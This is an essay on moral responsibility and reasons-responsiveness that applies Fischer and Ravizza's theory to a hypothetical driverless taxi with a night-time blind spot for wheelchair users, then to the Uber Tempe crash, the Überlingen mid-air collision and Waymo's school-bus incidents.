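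They prefer to keep regular receptivity and add a condition, which they call receptivity to the actual reason. There must be at least one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony fails this condition when he slaps you and meets it when he slaps Jessica, so the theory gives the right verdict on both. The drawback is that someone must specify when a reason in another scenario counts as the same reason.

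### Can the original account survive?

Todd and Tognazzini credit Fischer with being the first to see a version of their worry, and some of his earlier replies to other critics bear on it. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) discusses an agoraphobic and says that a theory built to capture the clear cases may have jarring results in hard ones without being wrong overall. He is also open to sorting an agent's responses into "spheres of responsiveness", so that reacting only in some extreme situation might not be enough for responsibility. This proposal concerned reactivity, and extending it to receptivity would not help with Tony, because slapping Jessica is hardly an extreme situation compared with slapping you.

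Fischer also suggests, more usefully, that people are blameworthy when they fail to do what they have sufficient moral reason to do, perhaps only if one could reasonably expect them to recognise that reason. He and Ravizza could therefore say of Tony, as they say of Fred, that he is responsible but not blameworthy. This answers much of the objection, since Todd and Tognazzini defend their verdict by asking how it could be fair to blame Tony. But Tony would still count as having control over an act when he could not recognise the only reason against it.

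Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, argues that gaps like Tony's are common and cause a deeper problem. In Heering's example, Razvan thinks sensibly about his relationship except when his partner smiles and tilts their head while talking to another man. Jealousy then prevents him from seeing any evidence of fidelity, and one day he ends the relationship. The same conditions would produce the same blindness again. Heering compares this to Achilles, whose near-invulnerability doesn't help him when an arrow hits his heel.

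One could reply that Razvan acted from a narrower, unreceptive mechanism that deals only with partners who smile and tilt their heads. Heering answers that we have no independent reason to divide Razvan up, so we would be choosing the mechanism to fit the verdict we wanted. The problem would also return, because any mechanism, however narrowly we describe it, can have a smaller gap inside it. A second Razvan, for example, might be blind only when the other man has a moustache.

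Heering concludes that control depends on whether the agent actually exercised the capacity to respond to reasons, not on what would have happened in other scenarios. This rejects Fischer and Ravizza's whole method of testing, so it is a much larger change than adding a condition.

### A taxi that misses wheelchair users

The driverless taxi has three components. Its camera model labels whatever is ahead. Its radar measures where solid objects are and how fast they move, but can't tell a person from a litter bin. A remote operator can recognise anyone she sees on the video, but she looks only when the software calls her. The radar and the operator work normally, but at night the camera model confidently labels every wheelchair user as a shopping trolley.

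Suppose for now that nothing compensates for this mistake. On a lit street, the taxi brakes for a pedestrian but not for a wheelchair user who is just as easy to see. If the model also labels a pedestrian pushing someone in a wheelchair as a trolley, the taxi brakes for one person but not for two, which is a reversal.

The question is whether the company acting through the taxi had the control that responsibility requires, since nobody would blame the taxi itself. If the pattern is regular enough, the company had that control even when the taxi hit a wheelchair user at night without registering her as a person. If the pattern isn't regular enough, the company lacks that control on every trip, including one at noon when the taxi recognises a pedestrian on a crossing but drives on because the company set it to give too much weight to punctuality. The company could then defend itself by pointing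 out that its taxi can't recognise wheelchair users at night. Tony's dilemma therefore applies to the company too, and the excuse is even less attractive when a company can use it.

The claim that a system receptive to some reasons is also receptive to others fails for machines. An engineer can run the model on a thousand night scenes and find that it recognises every pedestrian but no wheelchair users.

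If danger to people counts as one type of reason, the same test refutes the claim that receptivity is uniform within a type. One could make "danger to wheelchair users at night" a separate type, but Clarke's point would then apply, because the taxi would be blind to a whole type of reason. The claim is still useful to testers, because a gap within a type suggests that the model may be responding to the outline of someone walking rather than to people. Engineers who suspect this should test the model on someone who is crawling, has fallen or is sitting on the kerb.

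In principle, requiring receptivity to the actual reason gives the right verdict, that the company lacked control over the collision at night but not over the one at noon. But as Todd and Tognazzini state it, the condition is too easy for a system to meet, because it requires only one scenario in which the system recognises the reason. If there had been roadworks nearby, the software might have called the operator, who would have noticed the wheelchair user. In daylight, the camera model would have recognised the same woman in the same place. Changing the lighting makes no difference to Tony, because he is blind to the reason itself, whereas the taxi is blind to it only under some conditions, so changing those conditions is enough to produce the one scenario it needs.

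For a system, we should also hold fixed the conditions that regularly affect recognition, such as darkness and the absence of a call to the operator, and vary the rest, such as the street, the person's clothes and the taxi's speed. If we held everything fixed, the only scenario left would be the one that happened, and every failure would count as an inability. A camera that misses one pedestrian in ten at random would then count as unable to recognise each pedestrian it missed. We should also ask how often the system recognises the reason across the varied scenarios, because one success is not enough. We can keep the notion of receptivity to the actual reason in this stricter form.

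Heering could object that a smaller gap may remain inside any class of scenarios we choose. For example, the repaired taxi might recognise wheelchair users at night except when they are holding umbrellas. This is a good objection to a definition of control, but it matters less to a tester, who can divide the class again when someone finds such a gap. His own proposal, to look at how the system actually produced its action, suits an investigator who has the taxi's logs after a collision. A regulator can't use it to decide beforehand whether to allow the taxi on the road.

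### In general or in the case at hand?

The taxi's overall record would barely show its gap. Suppose it meets 100,000 situations with sufficient reason to brake, and only 50 involve wheelchair users at night. If it recognises 99.9 per cent of the others and none of the 50, its overall rate is 99.85 per cent. Closing the gap would raise that to 99.9 per cent. But what matters to a woman who goes home in her wheelchair after dark every evening in winter is the taxi's rate for wheelchair users at night, which is zero.

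One might conclude that regularity should be judged only for the kind of case at hand. An example from Heering seems to support this. An old trauma makes Katharina abuse almost anyone who annoys her, even when she sees why she shouldn't. But when David annoys her, she considers the reasons and holds her tongue. She seems to control herself with David, although she would fail with nearly everyone else. Her problem is with acting on reasons, not recognising them, but one can imagine someone who usually fails to recognise reasons and has a similar exception.

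Judging only the case at hand, however, would ignore the wider pattern, which is evidence about what the system responds to. If the taxi braked for wheelchair users at night and for hardly anyone else, an interviewer would doubt that it was recognising danger to people at all. But the pattern can't show that the system could have recognised a particular reason, which is the question after a collision. A system should therefore have to pass both tests, one on the wider pattern and one on the particular case. Failing the second should count only against its control in cases of that kind. Coates and Swenson treat Jared's gap in etiquette in much the same way.

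We also shouldn't judge the camera model as though it were the whole system. Heering quotes McKenna's observation that complex machines contain subsystems designed to shut down or give way in certain conditions. For example, a computer that is about to lose power may interrupt one program to save data. If we hold the program fixed and ask what it would do, we miss how the whole computer responds. Similarly, testing the camera model alone shows that it can't recognise a wheelchair user at night, but it doesn't show whether the taxi can.

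### Covering, limiting or leaving the gap

Each human eye has a blind spot, which people rarely notice because the other eye covers it. Tony has nothing inside him that could make up for his blindness to your pain. Engineers can connect the taxi's components in different ways, so the same defective model can be part of quite different systems.

| Arrangement | Wheelchair user in the taxi's path at night | Wheelchair user waiting at a crossing at night |
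|---|---|---|
| Radar brakes for any solid object in the path | Brakes | Does not give way |
| Operator watches every night trip | Brakes, if she reacts in time | Gives way |
| Taxi does not drive in the dark | No trip | No trip |
| Radar and operator rely on the camera model's label | Does not brake | Does not give way |

Radar covers only part of the gap. It stops the taxi from running into the wheelchair user, but it detects her only as an obstacle. When she waits at the kerb, nothing is in the taxi's path and the camera model still labels her a trolley, so the taxi doesn't let her cross. The wrong label can also affect how the software weighs its options. With another car close behind, it might reasonably bump a trolley rather than brake hard.

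The operator covers the gap more fully because she recognises a person. But she needs to see the road herself. If her screen shows only the objects that the camera model has marked as important, she will miss anyone the model misses. She also has to stay attentive through long nights in which almost nothing happens. If she reliably notices wheelchair users in time, the taxi as a whole has no blind spot for them, even if its camera model does.

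The company could instead keep the taxi off the road at night, whereas calling the night-time taxi a separate mechanism would leave it driving. If the ban is enforced, the scenarios in which the taxi would miss a wheelchair user do not occur. But the ban has to match the conditions that cause the blindness. If the model fails in poor light, a ban from sunset to sunrise does not cover underpasses or dark storms at noon, so the taxi needs a light sensor and a safe way to stop. A rule against driving near wheelchair users at night would be useless, because the taxi would have to recognise them to obey it.

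Razvan could limit his blind spot by avoiding parties or getting help with his jealousy. If he knows about it and does neither, he may be responsible for that earlier failure. Heering accepts this but distinguishes it from controlling the decision Razvan makes while jealous. He therefore supposes that Razvan is encountering his blind spot for the first time. A company can seldom credibly say the same about its taxi, because it could have tested the model on wheelchair users before carrying passengers. The company may lack control at the moment of the collision and still be responsible for sending out a taxi with a blind spot it hadn't tested for or had neglected.

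The last row of the table is the most troubling, because each decision behind it can look sensible. The camera engineers know that their model is weak on rare objects, but expect the radar to stop the taxi. The radar engineers find that the taxi keeps stopping for rubbish, so they make the radar ignore anything the camera model labels as harmless. The operators' manager has them look only when the model's confidence is low, and it labels the wheelchair a trolley with high confidence. The radar detects the wheelchair, and the operator would recognise its user at once, but neither ability affects what the taxi does. As with the broken loudspeaker, testers would find the gap only by running the whole system, in this case with a wheelchair user at night.

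### When the parts change at different times

Another criticism of Fischer and Ravizza is that they don't adequately account for people who are generally sane but have localised beliefs or desires that are incompatible with full responsibility. Someone might reason well about everything except a neighbour he falsely believes is poisoning his water. Systems can have similar local defects, and not only in their sensors. If the taxi's map wrongly marks a crossing as permanently closed, its software may approach too fast to stop for people there, although it behaves well at every other crossing. As with Tony, a verdict on the whole system would be too crude, but a test of that crossing would find the fault.

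According to the same criticism, fragmentation of the self over time can reduce a person's competence, and moral sanity requires at least some narrative unity in a person's plans and projects. A man might make a serious commitment every spring and see no reason to honour it by autumn. He could give orderly answers in every interview and still hardly be able to carry out a plan.

Something similar can happen to the taxi if separate teams update its components. In March, the taxi brakes for any solid object its radar detects, and an operator watches every night trip. In June, the radar team makes the radar ignore objects with harmless labels and relies on the operator to catch mistakes. In September, the operations team stops the routine watching because the radar had an excellent record in the spring. The camera model has not changed, and both updates may have passed their teams' tests. But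 by October, the taxi will no longer stop at night for a wheelchair user in its path, as it would have in March.

After a collision in October, we have to decide which of these taxis to judge. Carl Ginet suggested that Fischer and Ravizza stop talking about mechanisms and ask about the agent as he actually was when he acted. Fischer was open to this but replied that someone would still have to say what belongs to the agent "as he actually was". For the taxi, this should include the software versions and the operators' instructions on the night of the collision. The radar's good performance in March is no evidence that the taxi could have recognised the woman it hit in October.

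Fragmentation therefore need not make the taxi irregular at any particular time, since one version could have an understandable pattern even if the next version had a different one. The criticism applies less to a taxi than to a person, because a taxi has no life that a narrative must hold together. Fragmentation does weaken the evidence for regularity, because a test result may stop being true when any component changes, even one the test wasn't about. It also makes it easier to lose one component's cover for another when nobody remembers relying on it. The teams therefore need a record of which components cover for which others. They also need to repeat the night test with a wheelchair user after every update, even one that seems unrelated to wheelchairs.

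## What happened when components of real systems recognised different things?

We could stipulate what each component of the driverless taxi registered, and why that did or didn't change what the whole system did. Accident investigators have to establish this for real systems. Official records make doing so possible for a fatal car crash in Arizona in 2018 and a mid-air collision over Germany in 2002, and partly possible for a series of incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which driverless cars passed stopped school buses.

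The investigators looked for causes, not patterns of recognition, so they left open whether a third party could understand these systems. One accident isn't enough to answer that question, but the investigators also documented some of the rules the systems followed, and we can use those rules to work out what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

### A pedestrian with changing labels

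On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a car that used radar, cameras and a laser scanner to detect objects, and software to label them and predict their paths. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

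| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car and operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path | Car travels at 44 mph; operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Other (from laser scanner) | Stationary | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | No change |
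| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Software identifies an emergency and holds back braking; operator looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm sounds; software starts a gradual slowdown |
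| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel; car is travelling at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. For example, it usually assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It made no assumption about where an object labelled "other" was going, and treated it as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it treated the woman as a new object that seemed to be standing still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, not across it.

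The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted such a crossing from her speed, but only if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously.

A separate rule governed braking in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, provided this could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

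The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact if she had been paying attention. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as factors.

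The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash if Uber's system had not switched it off. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo said the two systems were not run together because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority.

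### Could an interviewer make sense of the car?

The NTSB explains in detail why the car didn't brake, but explaining a failure doesn't make a pattern understandable, as with the invented handover that missed some serious hazards. Suppose an interviewer asks whether the car would treat a person walking across its lane as a reason to brake. The answer depends partly on whether there is a crosswalk, which the interviewer could understand, since drivers expect more people there. But it also depends on whether the software keeps the same label for the person long enough, which has nothing to do with how much danger the person is in.

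The sensors had followed something across the road for more than four seconds, which was a reason to slow down whether it was a person, a bicycle or a car. A person beside a bicycle may be hard to classify, just as a person in fog is hard to detect. That may excuse the software's uncertainty about what she was, but not its discarding of her earlier positions.

The braking rule is strange in a different way. Suppose that after the one-second delay, the car can just avoid one pedestrian by braking at 7 m/s². Another pedestrian is a metre closer, so the same braking would leave the car travelling at about 8 mph when it reached him. The car brakes as hard as it can for the first pedestrian but slows only gradually for the second. Braking would achieve slightly less for the second pedestrian, so the reason to brake is slightly weaker and this isn't quite a reversal. But the car's response drops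 from the maximum to almost nothing. Uber's concern about false alarms applies equally to both pedestrians, so it doesn't explain the drop.

The rule mattered in Tempe. On a rough calculation, if the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact and had built up to a deceleration of 7 m/s² at the faster rate that Uber later allowed, it would have hit the woman at about 23 mph instead of 39. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the car's failure was one of receptivity, because it had not recognised that she was in danger. After that, its software had identified a collision course but withheld braking, which looks more like a failure of reactivity.

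Uber relied on the operator to cover for such failures. It trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people. But the software gave no signal when it started to hold back the brakes. For one second, as in the car with the broken loudspeaker, what it had detected did not reach the operator, who could have acted on it.

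### Two aircraft descend

In Tempe, most of the problems arose in one component. In the collision over Lake Constance on 1 July 2002, several components recognised the danger but gave incompatible instructions. A Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

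Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. TCAS first warns the pilots of nearby traffic and, if the danger continues, issues a resolution advisory telling them to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots have to carry out the advice. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radio traffic and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

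| Time (UTC) | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly | Instructor tells the pilot flying to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes his instruction | TCAS advises a climb; crew begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent; crew begins to descend |
| 21:34:59 | | Copilot says that TCAS advises a climb; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
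| 21:35:03 | Repeats his instruction | Crew acknowledges it and keeps descending | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS advises a faster descent; crew complies |
| 21:35:19 | Does not take in the Boeing's message | | Crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS advises a faster climb; copilot points this out | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collides with the Boeing at 34,890 feet | Collides with the Tupolev at 34,890 feet |

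The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and was busy with a delayed Airbus. He didn't know that maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert on his own system about two minutes before the collision, but couldn't get through to Zurich because of a fault in its telephones. An alarm sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody noticed it.

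The Tupolev crew had no clear rule about whom to obey. One document of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) required pilots to avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, while another allowed them to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual described keeping a lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. It gave warnings about the ground priority over TCAS, but did not specify whether TCAS or a controller took priority.

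The BFU identified two immediate causes: air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against their TCAS advisory. It also identified deeper causes, including that the rules about TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air navigation company tolerated a single controller working at night. It found that the Boeing crew had responded correctly to their advisory.

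### Whose instruction comes first?

By 21:34:56, the controller, both computers and both crews had recognised the same danger. Each crew's choice is easy to understand by itself, but the two were dangerous in combination. The Boeing crew followed the device designed for this kind of emergency, while the Tupolev crew followed the controller, whose job was to keep aircraft apart.

The controller had not told the Boeing's crew to descend, so following air traffic control would have meant staying at 36,000 feet. The table shows what would probably have happened if each crew had followed one source or the other and otherwise flown much as it did.

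| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing follows air traffic control and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | They miss each other | They miss each other |
| Tupolev follows air traffic control and descends | They collide | They miss each other |

The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so even the controller's late instruction would have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing had stayed level.

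Not every shared rule would have prevented the collision. Suppose every crew in the world followed TCAS unless a controller told them to do something else during the emergency. The Tupolev crew would have descended because the controller told them to, and the Boeing crew, with no new instruction from him, would have descended because TCAS told them to. Giving TCAS priority avoids this, because the computers on the two aircraft coordinate their advice, whereas the controller didn't know what either had advised.

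The two aircraft and the controller on the ground shared an arrangement for avoiding collisions that produced the outcome, which is a reason to treat them as one system, although one might doubt this because the aircraft belonged to different companies. An interviewer could hardly make sense of the system's pattern. If the controller had noticed nothing, the Tupolev crew would probably have followed the only instruction they had and climbed. His recognising the danger probably turned a near miss into a collision, whereas an extra vote for braking can only help a car to brake. An observer who knew the crews' training and manuals might have predicted this, but nothing about the danger explains why both aircraft should descend.

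Officials disagreed afterwards about what the rules had required. DW reported that European officials thought pilots had to follow the onboard system, while Russian officials said their pilots should consider both the system and the controller, then decide. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller told them before, during or after it. In 2004, it added that the rules should be uniform and should forbid pilots to manoeuvre against an advisory. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

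### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

At Überlingen, a person's instruction prevailed over a machine's correct advice. Something similar happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, when a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed a school bus that was picking up students. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the following sequence, without exact times for each step:

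1. The bus stopped in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.
2. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. After another passenger vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
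5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and a vehicle behind it did the same.

Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account, published in March 2026, is preliminary and gives no probable cause. It does not explain why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or how the car's software had labelled the bus. So although the answer was wrong and the car drove on after receiving it, we can't yet conclude that human error caused the incident.

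The question combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that either condition was not met. As with the court that votes only on its verdict, a single answer to a combined question conceals the judgements behind it. If the car had sent the two questions separately, it could have compared each answer with what its own sensors detected. The NTSB has not said whether that would have helped.

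The Austin case was one of many. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an evaluation of Waymo in October 2025. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, cites a media report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. In December, Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. School Bus Fleet reports that officials in Austin's school district counted at least 19 violations, and that incidents continued after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added another incident, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation.

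On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing. Waymo had told NHTSA that it finished updating the affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall, but most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after that date. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Opening the inquiry does not mean that NHTSA has found that the update failed. The higher number of incidents after the update also does not show that the cars became worse at recognising buses, since there may have been more cars on the road, more time for incidents to occur, or more people looking out for them.

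We don't have enough evidence to say that Waymo's cars have a blind spot for stopped school buses and so raise the same dilemma as Tony. The car in Austin stopped before any other vehicle did, so something in it had responded to the scene. We also don't know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars have waited for correctly, or whether the failures share a cause that an interviewer could accept, such as low sun hiding the lights.

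The incidents may have no common cause. The NTSB's preliminary account describes a consultation with remote staff only in the 12 January incident. In the others, the software may have passed the bus without any such consultation. If so, investigators would have found two separate faults that endanger the same children, one in how the car recognises a bus and one in how it uses a person's answer.

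### Changing a component or changing the rule

The three cases led to different repairs. Uber had made the changes in the table by the time it resumed testing in December 2018.

| Case | What went wrong | Change to a component | Change to the combination rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | One component's labels kept changing, and braking waited for an inattentive operator | Software keeps an object's path history when its label changes, and allows for people crossing away from crosswalks | Software no longer holds back emergency braking; Volvo's system stays on, with a rule of priority |
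| Überlingen | Two sources gave opposite instructions, and no settled rule ranked them | Not the main repair | TCAS advisories take priority over controllers' instructions |
| Waymo | Cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses | Software update through the recall | None in the published documents |

Either kind of repair might have saved the woman in Tempe. When Uber simulated the crash with its new software, the car recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Volvo's simulation suggests that leaving Volvo's braking system on would probably have saved her too, even with Uber's old software. Both companies had an interest in favourable results, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors.

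Keeping the path history fixes the fault in which a new label erased a person's predicted movement. Letting a second system brake can also compensate for undiscovered faults, at the risk of more false alarms. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped holding back the brakes. But this is weak evidence about faster roads, because Uber was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe.

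Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. The chime makes the operator more likely to be watching the road when a human needs to intervene, but it doesn't improve anyone's judgement about pedestrians.

More accurate components would have helped much less at Überlingen. The TCAS computers had detected the conflict and given compatible advice, and a more sensitive detector would still have told the Tupolev crew to climb while the controller was telling them to descend. A change to the rules for reversing TCAS advice might have helped. TCAS can reverse its advice if a crew does the opposite of what it recommends, but only when several conditions hold, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft stayed so nearly level as they descended that these conditions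 were never met. The BFU also recommended sending advisories automatically to controllers. The controller in Zurich would then have received them directly, instead of depending on a radio message that he did not take in.

The cases don't show that either people or machines should always have the final say. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have corrected the software. Over Lake Constance, a crew followed a controller's instruction instead of correct advice from TCAS, and in Austin, a car that had rightly stopped drove on just after a person gave it a wrong answer. A sensible rule of priority has to depend on the information available to each source at that moment. TCAS deserves priority in the last seconds before a collision because it has information about what the other aircraft has been advised to do, not because computers are generally better than controllers.

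One possible rule for school buses would keep a car stationary whenever either its own sensors or the remote agent detected an active stop signal. The rule would sometimes strand a car beside a bus with a broken stop arm, but that seems acceptable to protect children who are crossing. It would have helped on 12 January only if the car's sensors had detected the lights or the arms, and the NTSB has not said whether they did.

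NHTSA's inquiry will examine what caused the incidents after the update. If most of them came after wrong answers from remote staff, better recognition software will help only where it raises the car's confidence enough that it doesn't request help, and Waymo will also have to change how its cars use the staff's answers. If the cars mostly passed buses without requesting help, Waymo chose the right kind of repair, but it doesn't work yet.
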